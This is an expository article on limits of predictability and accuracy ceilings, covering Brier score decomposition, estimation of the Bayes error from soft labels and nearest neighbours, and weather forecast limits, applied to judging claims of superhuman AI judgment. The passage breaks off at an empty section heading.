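# Limits of predictability and how to judge claims of superhuman AI judgment

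## What sets the limit on how accurate a judgment can be?

Predictability is the degree to which a judge can know a future event, or a hidden fact such as a disease, from the evidence at hand. It has a limit for most outcomes people care about. The best possible forecast for the roll of a fair die gives each face one chance in six. If two patients have identical records, a doctor who has only those records cannot tell which one will have a stroke within the year. Meteorologists, physicists and sociologists have studied such limits for decades. The limits now matter for assessing AI systems too, because these systems make forecasts and diagnoses alongside human experts, and some people call their judgment superhuman.

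The *ceiling* for a set of questions is the best accuracy that any judge could reach on them from a stated body of information. Without knowing the ceiling, one cannot tell from a score how much room there is for improvement. If an AI system and a respected expert get the same score on the same thousand questions, both may have extracted nearly all the useful information in the evidence, in which case no later system will do much better. It is also possible that both missed most of that information, and that the expert was a weak standard of comparison.

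### Scoring a forecast

The stated body of information, meaning everything the judge may know when answering, is called the *information set*. For a weather forecaster it might be all measurements up to six o'clock this evening, and for a radiologist it might be one scan and the patient's age. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, define it formally as a sub-σ-algebra, which amounts to a list of every yes-or-no fact the forecaster can check before answering.

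The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster states a probability f between 0 and 1, the outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average of (f − Y)² over all questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect record scores 0. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, though some tournaments double the score. The formula squares the error so that forecasters can expect to score best by stating what they really believe.

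The score on any one question can still look unfair. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right probability for a six is 1/6, but this forecast never gets a perfect score. Its penalty is 0.03 when another face comes up and 0.69 when the six does. A forecaster who rules out a six gets a perfect score on five rolls out of six. Over many rolls, though, the correct forecast does better, with an average penalty of 0.139 compared with 0.167 for ruling out a six.

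Forecasts are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but calibrated forecasters can differ greatly in accuracy. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains on exactly every other day. One forecaster says 50% every evening, and another has a crystal ball and is always right, yet both are calibrated. In a similar pair in *Calibeating* (2022), the forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.25, and the perfect forecaster has a score of 0.

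### The lowest possible error

Let p be the probability of the event given the information set: the share of yes outcomes among all cases that look the same to a judge who has that information and no more. With probability p the event happens and the judge's penalty is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the penalty is f². The expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f².

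Adding and subtracting p² turns this into p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The average over all the questions is then

expected Brier score = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(f − p)²].

No judge can reduce E[p(1 − p)]. It is the *lowest possible error*, the accuracy ceiling expressed as an error, and a judge reaches it by using the information perfectly and stating f = p every time. It measures the *irreducible uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given the information set, and it is zero only if the information settles every answer. The other quantity, E[(f − p)²], is the error a judge adds by stating probabilities that differ from p.

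The derivation assumes that the judge has no clues from outside the information set and that the recorded outcomes are correct, which in medicine they often are not. A judge who has seen some of the answers can beat the limit. Partly for this reason, *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* (Rosenthal and Sabuncu, 2025) urges suspicion of medical AI studies that report near-perfect accuracy, because information may have leaked from the test cases into the training data.

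Aldous (2019) uses the formula in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* to show that organizers can rank forecasters by their scores, luck aside, without knowing any true probabilities. Everyone in a tournament answers the same questions, so E[p(1 − p)] is the same for all of them, and the difference between two expected scores equals the difference between two shortfalls. But organizers can't tell from the scores how large anyone's shortfall is. A score of 0.17 may consist of 0.17 of irreducible uncertainty and no shortfall, or 0.05 of irreducible uncertainty and a shortfall of 0.12.

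Suppose half of a set of questions have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5. A judge who states exactly these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the first half and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second, so the lowest possible expected score over the whole set is the average, 0.17.

If the judge must answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, the best policy is to pick the likelier answer. It fails on 10% of the 0.9 questions and half of the 0.5 questions, or 30% overall. This is the *Bayes error*, the lowest possible rate of mistakes when each case must get one category. No judge can therefore beat 70% accuracy on these questions. Medical studies often report the *AUC* instead, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition ranks above a randomly chosen person without it (ties count half). The highest possible AUC in the example is about 0.74, compared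 with 1 for a perfect ranking.

A judge who always says 0.7, the overall frequency, is off by 0.2 on every question. This adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the best possible expected score of 0.17, raising it to 0.21. A second judge can tell the two kinds of question apart, but each forecast is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, so they add 0.1² = 0.01 and raise the expected score from 0.17 to 0.18.

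These shortfalls differ in kind as well as in size. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits a judge's shortfall into miscalibration and lost information. The erratic judge is only miscalibrated. Events given 80% and events given 100% both happen 90% of the time, so anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes could correct the numbers. The judge who always says 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has lost the distinction between the two sorts of question, and relabeling the forecasts can't recover it.

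### Why a ceiling belongs to an information set

Suppose a new source of information divides the 0.5 questions into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The best attainable score on those questions falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Over the whole set, the lowest possible Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.125 and the Bayes error from 30% to 15%, although the events themselves haven't changed. A judge who gives the same answers as before still scores 0.17, which used to be the best possible score but is now 0.045 worse than the best possible.

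So a ceiling on accuracy applies only to a particular set of information. Holzmann and Eulert prove that adding information never worsens the best possible expected score, and improves it unless the best forecasts stay exactly the same. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. If another source divided the 0.9 questions into 0.82 and 0.98, the best yes-or-no answer would still be yes on all of them, so the Bayes error would not change, but the lowest possible Brier score on those questions would drop from 0.09 to about 0.084.

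The rule covers only ideal forecasts. Actual judges can misread new evidence and do worse with it. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that we can't say in general which of two imperfectly calibrated forecasters will rank higher, even if one is strictly better informed.

Rosenthal and Sabuncu argue that in medicine, larger models and more computing power can help extract the last useful detail from existing data, but only new kinds of measurement, such as genomic profiles of a tumor, can change the limit on accuracy. More data of the same kind may not help. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the outcome under one condition, but all the training data come from a second condition, where the coin has no influence. A million more examples from the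 second condition would not reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about the coin, while one example from the first would remove it. Whether an uncertainty is "reducible" therefore depends on which observations the forecaster can collect.

The limit on accuracy also depends on the question. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, calculates the limit for a series with a twelve-step cycle when the forecaster knows only its present value. Under the logarithmic score, which, like the Brier score, grades probability forecasts, the most any method can gain over ignoring that value is 0.14 units one step ahead, practically nothing six steps ahead, and 0.49 units twelve steps ahead. A poor forecast six steps ahead would therefore not be evidence of a poor method.

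### Does a single event have a true probability?

The example gave a value for p, but for a real event it is far from clear what p is. Frequentists take a probability to be the share of successes in a long run of similar trials. Personalists take it to be a person's degree of belief, as shown by the odds at which they would bet. Others think of it as a physical tendency of the situation. Dawid tests these views on the risk that a man called Sam will die within twelve months and finds none of them satisfactory. To get a frequency, one needs a group of people like Sam. Grouping by age and smoking gives one figure, and adding drinking and exercise gives another. Adding everything there is to know about Sam shrinks the group to Sam alone. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. More data may not help, because a student's risk of failing a statistics exam could be the student's failure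 rate across all exams or the failure rate of all students in statistics, and both are defensible. Dawid says in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist.

There can still be a ceiling on accuracy, because a ceiling requires less. Dawid also shows that if two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can be used to select, their forecasts must converge in the long run. The information therefore determines the best forecasts for a long series, even though changing the forecast for Sam, or for any finite number of people, would not break calibration. Dawid's result gives no general method for computing these forecasts. A ceiling also doesn't require chance in nature. Even if a complete description of the world would determine every outcome, a judge with a less complete description would still do best with probabilities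 between 0 and 1.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reject the word "unpredictable" because, they argue, statements about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". A person's life course may be hard to predict from today's surveys but easy to predict from data that nobody yet collects. They add that researchers can never know whether they have removed all avoidable error. This is a good argument against claims about the limit given all the information anyone might ever gather. It has less force against a claim about a specific set of information, such as the limit on predicting five-year survival from age, tumor stage and tumor grade. That limit is a definite quantity, although statisticians have to estimate it indirectly because p is hidden in real data.

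### Murphy's decomposition and its misleading term

The best-known breakdown of the Brier score is the one that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It needs only forecasts and outcomes, which is why it is so popular. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For group k, let f_k be that probability, w_k the group's share of all questions, and q_k the frequency with which its events happened. Let ȳ be the overall frequency, or base rate. Then

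Brier score = Σ w_k(f_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The three terms are *reliability* (a measure of miscalibration, so lower is better), *resolution* (how far the forecasts separate likely from unlikely events) and *uncertainty*. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra, which begins with the same step as the derivation above, but with the observed frequency q_k in place of p. The result is the reliability term plus the average of q_k(1 − q_k), which equals the uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the resolution.

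For the judges in the example the expected values are:

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Knows the two groups, errs by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Perfect use of the original information | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Perfect use of the new source as well | 0 | 0.085 | 0.21 | 0.125 |

The uncertainty term is the score of somebody who always states the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a useful forecast should beat this benchmark, and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls it "the score to beat". MacKay also describes the term as "intrinsic and unavoidable", and *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls it variance that is "out of control". Both phrases are fair if they mean that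 a forecaster cannot change how often the events happen, but wrong if a reader takes them to mean that the term is a floor on error. Two of the judges in the table have no shortfall given their information, and both score well below 0.21. The lowest possible error is the uncertainty term minus the greatest resolution that the information allows. The decomposition does not supply that greatest resolution, only the resolution that a judge achieved.

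The benchmark also varies between sets of questions. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day scores 0.09. That takes no skill, yet it is far better than the 0.17 of the perfect judge in the example. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and you can't tell from the score alone whether a judge is near the limit.

### Four claims about superhuman judgment

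The word "superhuman" is loose. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or humanity as a whole. Even a well-defined comparison can go wrong in the execution: *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims about the language benchmarks of its time and found the tests so flawed that they supported neither the claims nor their opposite. For judgment under uncertainty, four claims need separate evidence:

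1. The system is better than a typical person.
2. It is better than the best individuals.
3. It is better than the best human *aggregate forecast* (one forecast made by combining several, for example by taking the median), when people and system have equal information.
4. It is near the ceiling.

An AI system can satisfy claims 1 to 3 and fail claim 4. Suppose everyone has access to the new source in the example, so that the lowest possible Brier score is 0.125, but no human understands its significance. A typical person states the base rate and scores 0.21. The best individuals tell the 0.9 questions from the rest, err at random by 0.1, and score 0.18. The average of many such individuals' forecasts scores close to 0.17 if their errors are independent. The AI uses the source but adjusts its forecasts too little. It says 0.4 where the right answer is 0.2, and 0.6 where the right answer is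 0.8, so it scores 0.20 on those questions and 0.145 overall. The AI beats every individual and the crowd, but 0.02 of avoidable error remains, which is almost half the gap between the crowd's score and the lowest possible score.

Even the best aggregate of many able people falls short of the most accurate judgment possible, partly because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors that people share. Aldous expects shared errors to be common, because contestants who judge the same incomplete evidence will tend to lean the same way. The person who combines the forecasts also has only the forecasts to work with, as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) stresses, and cannot recover evidence that they do not reveal. In an example adapted from Young, two coins are tossed, each of two forecasters sees one coin, and the question is whether the coins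 match. Each forecaster rightly says 50%. Every sensible way of combining the two forecasts also gives 50% and a Brier score of 0.25, while a judge who saw both coins would score 0.

Claim 3 requires equal information for a related reason. If only the AI had the new source, it could score 0.16 and beat a human crowd that had reached its own ceiling of 0.17. The AI would lead only because it had the extra source, and it would still be short of its own ceiling.

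Claim 4 does not imply any of the others either. In predicting the roll of a fair die, a schoolchild who knows the odds, an actuary and the most capable AI system are all at the ceiling, so none of them can expect to beat the others.

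## How can the lowest possible error be estimated from data?

The lowest possible error depends on p, the probability of the event given the information set, but real data contain only outcomes. A hospital's records, for example, show which patients had a stroke but not how likely each patient was to have one. Detailed records are almost never identical, so statisticians can't estimate p by counting strokes among patients with the same record. They have to estimate the limit indirectly, and most of their methods estimate the Bayes error, the lowest possible rate of mistakes.

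### Nearest neighbors

The oldest method uses similar cases in place of identical ones. A nearest-neighbor classifier finds the most similar recorded case and copies its label, or category. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this classifier's error is at most twice the Bayes error. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) describes the error as the rate at which two independent labels for the same case disagree. With that much data, the neighbor is practically a copy of the case and has the same probability p of a yes. One label is therefore yes and the other no with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p.

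In the earlier set of questions, half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5, so the Bayes error is 30%. The two labels disagree on 18% of the first half and 50% of the second, so the nearest-neighbor error is 34%. The 34% alone shows that the Bayes error is at most 34% and at least (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.34))/2, or about 22%. The disagreement rate also gives the lowest possible Brier score exactly, because that score is the average of p(1 − p), which is half the disagreement rate, or 0.17.

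Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested such bounds with limited data in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*. They generated artificial cases in clusters and nested spheres, so that they could compute the true Bayes error, and ran over 2,500 simulations for each setting. Their program set aside one case at a time, predicted its label by a vote among its k nearest neighbors, and recorded the share of wrong predictions. They took the lowest error over many values of k as an upper estimate of the Bayes error and used a formula to calculate a lower estimate from it. With nine neighbors, for example, the lower estimate is three quarters of the upper one.

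These estimates were generally the most accurate of those tested, but they needed a lot of data. To keep 95% of the estimation errors within a range of five percentage points, Wheat and colleagues needed at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 per class when each case had only four features (measurements). In one setting with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, the lower estimate could be 5 points too high or almost 10 points too low.

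In high-dimensional data, where each case has many features, the nearest neighbor is usually far away. Suppose the features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one feature, a box around a case that contains 1% of the data covers 1% of the feature's range. With ten features, the box must cover 63% of each range, and with a hundred, over 95%, so the cases inside it are hardly similar. A distant neighbor tends to have a different p, so copying its label causes extra mistakes. The upper estimate is still valid, apart from sampling luck, because an actual classifier made that many errors, but it may be far too high. The lower estimate may exceed the true Bayes error, because its formula assumes unlimited data, and a mediocre system can then seem to have no room for improvement.

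### Overlapping classes

Another family of methods measures how much the classes overlap. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) describe how common the features x are among yes cases and no cases, and let π₁ and π₀ be the two classes' shares of all cases. The best answer at x is the class with the larger product, so

Bayes error = 1 − ∫ max(π₁f₁(x), π₀f₀(x)) dx.

With one feature, this is the area that lies under both curves. If the curves do not overlap the error is zero.

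The curves are unknown, but one can estimate them by putting a small smooth bump on every data point and adding up the bumps. The result depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Wheat and colleagues note that with many features this method tends to underestimate the error, probably because each point sits under its own bump and so looks too typical of its class.

*Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) uses a method without curves. The method joins all the cases into the shortest possible network without loops, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links between cases of different classes. Many such links mean the classes overlap heavily. But the links also depend on the distances between cases, which become less informative as the number of features grows. In the 20-feature setting above, the upper bound from a spanning tree was 2 to 18 points too high.

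Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, estimated the Bayes error itself by writing it as a combination of divergences, which measure how different two distributions are. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, object that this method requires smooth density curves with known upper and lower limits on their height, which practitioners seldom know.

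### Averaging soft labels

All these methods need the features of every case. A simpler method is available if someone can supply p itself. A probability attached to a case is a *soft label*, while a hard label names a single category. The best yes-or-no answer to a case is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed simply averaging this quantity over the n cases:

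estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

In the running example, this gives the correct 30%. The method requires no model and no access to the inputs, so a hospital could apply it to a list of probabilities without releasing any patient's record. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, however many features each case has.

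But exact soft labels are rare. One substitute is the share of people who choose each category. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and a companion set, CIFAR-10H, provides labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test pictures. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two, in four different ways, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the errors of several trained networks. The best network, a Vision Transformer, had an error below the estimated Bayes error in all four versions, which should be impossible.

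The researchers first suspected that the network had benefited from test pictures that also appeared in its training data. Its error rose slightly when they replaced the duplicates and much more on a fresh test set, but stayed below the supposed limit. A better explanation was that the two groups of labelers had different information. The makers of CIFAR-10 had found the pictures by searching for terms such as "cat" and then shrunk them to 32 × 32 pixels, so the labels came partly from the search terms and the original pictures. The people who labeled the pictures for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure, so their votes overstated the uncertainty in the original labels.

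Ishida and colleagues then graded the network against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes. Its error was now equal to the estimated limit or slightly above it, and they concluded that the network had reached the limit for this set, or was about to. By definition, any classifier that always gives the most popular answer reaches this limit. The comparison therefore shows that the network nearly always agreed with the majority of the labelers, but it could not have shown that the network was better than the majority.

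For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, the same procedure gave an error of 3.85% for a standard network and an estimated limit of 3.48%. Ishida and colleagues also applied the method to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, after converting the reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error ranged from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. Because the hard labels are the conference's own decisions, such an estimate measures how well the scores predict those decisions, which may be mistaken. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the exercise with 32,829 submissions, instead interpret it as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

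Using a model's confidence as the soft label can make the estimate too low, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a network assigns 99% probability to a label when it should assign 90%, the formula gives an unavoidable error of 1% instead of 10%. Ishida and colleagues tried this method with networks trained on artificial data, and the estimate was too low in three of four settings.

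### The bias from having few labels

Vote shares can make the estimated Bayes error too low even if every vote is an independent draw with the right probability. Suppose every case is truly 50/50, so the Bayes error is 0.5, and each case gets two labels. Half the time the labels agree, the vote share is 0 or 1, and the formula gives an error of 0. The other half of the time they disagree and it gives 0.5. The average is 0.25, half the true value. With five labels, the split is 5–0 in one case out of 16, 4–1 in five, and 3–2 in ten, so the average is (0 + 5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4)/16, or about 0.31.

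| Labels per case | Estimate if every case is 50/50 (true value 0.5) | Estimate if every case is 90/10 (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.100 |

The formula always takes the smaller share, and chance makes that share too small on average when the true split is close to even. Adding more cases does not remove this bias, because the errors lean in the same direction and do not cancel out. The bias makes the domain look more predictable than it is, so a system that has reached the limit will seem to have room to improve.

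Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias is never upward and that it shrinks as the number of labels per case, m, grows. When p differs from 0.5, the bias for a case is at most p(1 − p)/(m|2p − 1|), so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/m. When p is exactly 0.5, it shrinks only as fast as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The overall rate depends on how many cases have p close to 0.5.

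For CIFAR-10, with 50 labels per picture, the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is uninformative because a two-class Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276. It assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels, but the people who saw the shrunken pictures disagreed more than that. If the Bayes error for their votes is 0.5%, or 0.005, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0095, which is still far better than 0.557 but larger than the Bayes error itself.

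One can remove the bias if another source shows which category is truly more likely for each case. The estimate then averages the vote share of the other category, even when that share is larger. Ishida and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average, but anyone with such a source already knows the best possible answer to every case.

### Repairing distorted soft labels

More votes cannot correct a systematic distortion like the one in CIFAR-10H. For this problem Ushio and colleagues assume that each case has a distorted soft label and also one hard label from the process of interest, such as a doctor's stated confidence and the patient's actual outcome. They then calibrate the soft labels against the hard ones by a method called isotonic regression:

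1. Sort the cases by soft label, from lowest to highest.
2. Replace the soft labels with the sequence of numbers that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from the hard labels.
3. Put the new numbers into the formula for the Bayes error.

Suppose six sorted cases have the hard labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the sequence becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is 1/6. Six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of cases, n, grows, if the distorted labels rank the cases correctly. The estimate's error shrinks as 1/∛n, slower than the 1/√n for exact soft labels.

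The ranking condition is essential because soft labels can be calibrated but uninformative, like the forecasts of someone who says 50% every evening. Ushio and colleagues point out that if two equally common classes are perfectly distinguishable but every case has the soft label 0.5, the estimated Bayes error is 0.5 and the true one is 0. Calibration recovers the limit for a judge who sees only the soft label. This equals the limit for a judge who sees the whole case only if the soft label keeps all the relevant information, which a correct ranking ensures. In simulations without other noise, the estimates were still almost indistinguishable from the truth as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

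Repaired estimates are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true limit. Ushio and colleagues use a test called FeeBee, which Cedric Renggli and colleagues published in 2021. It replaces a known share ρ of the hard labels with coin flips. The Bayes error must then rise to ρ/2 plus (1 − ρ) times its old value, so a true error of 10% becomes 30% when half the labels are random. An estimator loses points when its answers fall outside the range this formula allows. Isotonic regression did well on most of the data sets, while sorting the labels into bins worked well or badly depending on the number of bins. The test can expose a bad estimator, but a high score doesn't prove that an estimator is accurate, because one that assumed an original error of zero and always answered ρ/2 would get a perfect score on every data set.

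Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to the AUC, which is more useful than accuracy for rare conditions. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that always says no is 99% accurate. Let p and p′ be the soft labels of two randomly chosen cases and θ the share of people with the condition. The highest possible AUC is

1 − E[min(p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p))] / (2θ(1 − θ)).

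For the running example, this gives the 0.74 stated earlier. Rare conditions require more data. With 10,000 exact soft labels and a known θ, the guaranteed margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.04 if half the people have the condition, but 0.19 if 1% do, which is too wide to tell a good diagnostic test from a perfect one.

### More than two categories

*Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends the formula to any number of categories. The best answer for each case is the most probable category, so the chance of error is 1 minus the largest probability, and the estimate is the average of this value over all cases. A case with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contributes 0.4. The paper also reduces the effect of a few badly corrupted labels by splitting the data into groups, estimating the lowest possible error in each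 group and taking the median.

With all ten classes, the estimated limit for CIFAR-10H is 4.6%, but a network had already achieved an error of 0.5% on the original labels. For Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes, the estimate is 28%, but the best network's error was 3.1%. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the networks may have overfitted the test sets, or that the labelers, who might not be experts, made many mistakes. Both estimates are about nine times the error a network has achieved, so neither is a plausible limit for the original task. Mistakes by the labelers, who worked from blurry pictures, seem the more likely cause.

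Jeong and colleagues also estimate that nobody who knows only the movie could predict whether a user will like it with an error below about 31%. They mention that information about the user would help, so the limit applies only to predictions based on the movie alone. The estimate has another problem, because they converted ratings of 0.5 to 5 stars into probabilities by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, which turns four stars into 0.78. If every user gave a movie four stars, the formula would give an unavoidable error of 22% even though the users agreed completely.

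When each case has only one hard label, the method averages the labels of nearby cases. In a simulation with two features, this worked once there were about 10,000 cases. With many features, it has the same problem as the nearest-neighbor bounds, because it relies on distant cases being similar.

### Artificial data with a known limit

One can also build realistic data for which the limit is known, instead of estimating the limit for real data. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn random noise into pictures through reversible steps. Each class starts from its own bell-shaped cloud of noise. Reversible steps lose no information, so the pictures have exactly the same Bayes error as the clouds, for which it can be computed. A setting called temperature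 changes how widely the clouds spread and therefore how much they overlap. By adjusting it, the researchers could produce pictures that resembled a standard benchmark and had almost any Bayes error they wanted.

They found that leading image classifiers came very close to the best possible accuracy in some cases but not in all. Because the limit is known for the artificial pictures, any shortfall on them must come from the classifier, which is seldom certain with real data. But this limit applies to the real pictures only to the extent that the flow has reproduced the real classes and their overlap, and nobody can check this without knowing the real limit. According to Ushio and colleagues, the method also needs a prohibitive amount of memory for high-dimensional data.

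### Extrapolating learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. The usual way to extrapolate it is to fit a formula such as

error(n) = E∞ + A·n^(−α),

where n is the number of training cases and the constant E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers also use the formula with model size or computing power in place of n. Ishida and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Tom Henighan and colleagues separated reducible from irreducible error in this way to study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

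Suppose a model's error is 30% with 1,000 training cases, 22% with 10,000 and 18% with 100,000. The first tenfold increase in data reduces the error by 8 points and the second by 4. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones will be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4 points, so E∞ is 14%. But a small change in the last measurement changes this estimate a lot. If it had been 19%, the same formula would give an E∞ of about 17%, and if it had been 17%, about 9%. With a test set of 1,500 cases, a difference of one percentage point is ordinary sampling error.

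Even a precisely estimated E∞ may not be the lowest possible error, because it describes one model family trained on one kind of data. Suppose one class forms a ring around the other, with a clear gap between them. The Bayes error is zero, but a classifier that can only draw a straight line will keep making mistakes however many cases it is trained on, and its error curve will flatten well above zero. A more flexible model would reach a lower error.

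Flaws in the data can also flatten the curve. If the training cases lack a pattern that matters in the test cases, adding more cases like them will not supply it, as in Young's example of the hidden coin. If 5% of the answers used for grading are wrong at random, even a perfect judge will have a measured error of 5%. A curve that looks flat may also still be falling slowly. In experiments by Ishida and colleagues on artificial data, small networks needed far more cases to approach the true limit than the soft-label formula needed to estimate it. Similar plateaus from very different model families are better evidence of a limit than one plateau, but models that share inputs and faulty labels can all level off at the same error.

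### Disagreement is not uncertainty about the outcome

The soft-label formula is the easiest of these methods to misuse. It requires the probability of the outcome, but researchers usually have the share of experts who chose a particular answer, which can be higher or lower than that probability.

An estimate of the Bayes error based on expert votes can be too low or too high. If ten experts are asked whether the next roll of a fair die will be a six, all ten will say no. The share voting yes is 0, so the estimated error is also 0, yet the best answer is wrong one time in six. Similarly, a panel of doctors may agree that a certain kind of lump is harmless although a tenth of such lumps turn out to be cancer. The estimate is too high if a faint sign on a scan always means cancer but half the radiologists overlook it. Their votes on these scans split evenly, so the formula gives an error of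 50%, but a judge who knew the sign would make no mistakes on them.

The same problem is worse in forecasting. An election happens once, so nobody can collect repeated outcomes for it, and any soft label has to come from forecasters or a model. Forecasters who all trust the same misleading poll will agree closely on a wrong probability.

Calibration against real outcomes can correct part of this. With a long record of die rolls, it would raise the vote share of 0 to the correct 1/6. It would also raise the evenly split scans from 50% to 100% if all those patients turned out to have cancer. But if the panel also splits evenly over some healthy patients, calibration cannot separate them from the patients with cancer. Sampling error aside, the error estimated from the calibrated votes is then the lowest possible for someone who sees only the votes, and it may be much lower for someone who sees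 the scans. If a second panel's opinions replace biopsy results as the outcomes, the estimate shows only how well the first panel's votes predict the second panel's.

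## Have limits of prediction measured in other fields held?

Researchers in other fields have published limits on prediction, some of them decades ago, so we can compare these limits with what forecasters later achieved. Meteorologists derived a limit on weather forecasts from theory and simulation. Sociologists inferred one for life outcomes after 160 teams failed to predict the same outcomes accurately, and network scientists calculated one for human movement from phone records.

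### Weather and the growth of small errors

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a computer model calculates what will happen next. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and far apart. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny errors can grow exponentially even in a very simple system. Exponential growth alone sets no final limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, because if errors double every two days, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days.

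Lorenz's 1969 argument is stronger. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometers across. Errors spread from small motions to larger ones, and they grow faster in smaller motions. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized storms to storms twice as large, and each earlier doubling in size took 63% as long as the next. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* describes a standard model of turbulence that gives this ratio. From the largest step down, the steps take 5, 3.1, 2.0 and 1.3 days and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 13.5 days. Detecting ever smaller motions would therefore extend forecasts by less and less time.

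Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated the limit with the model that the European weather center ECMWF uses for its daily forecasts. From each of six dates in December 2015 and June 2016 they ran ten 20-day forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. They considered all skill lost once the ten forecasts differed from each other as much as randomly chosen weather for the season. When the initial differences were as large as the errors in current measurements, this took 10 to 12 days. When they were a tenth as large, it took 14 to 15 days. The growth of the error closely followed the formula

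dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of existing large-scale errors, and β represents the new error that small-scale motions keep adding. Because of β, the error grows quickly even from a nearly perfect start. When Zhang and colleagues put an initial error of one ten-billionth into the formula, the forecast lasted hardly any longer.

The limit is shorter for smaller weather systems, at under three days for features less than 200 km across. It is also an average, and *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) points out that single forecasts can fail much sooner. The experiment's main weakness is that it uses the same model to make the forecasts and to represent the atmosphere, so it measures how predictable the model is. A second, finer model showed similar error growth, but Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day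 simulations with it.

### A test that used the later weather

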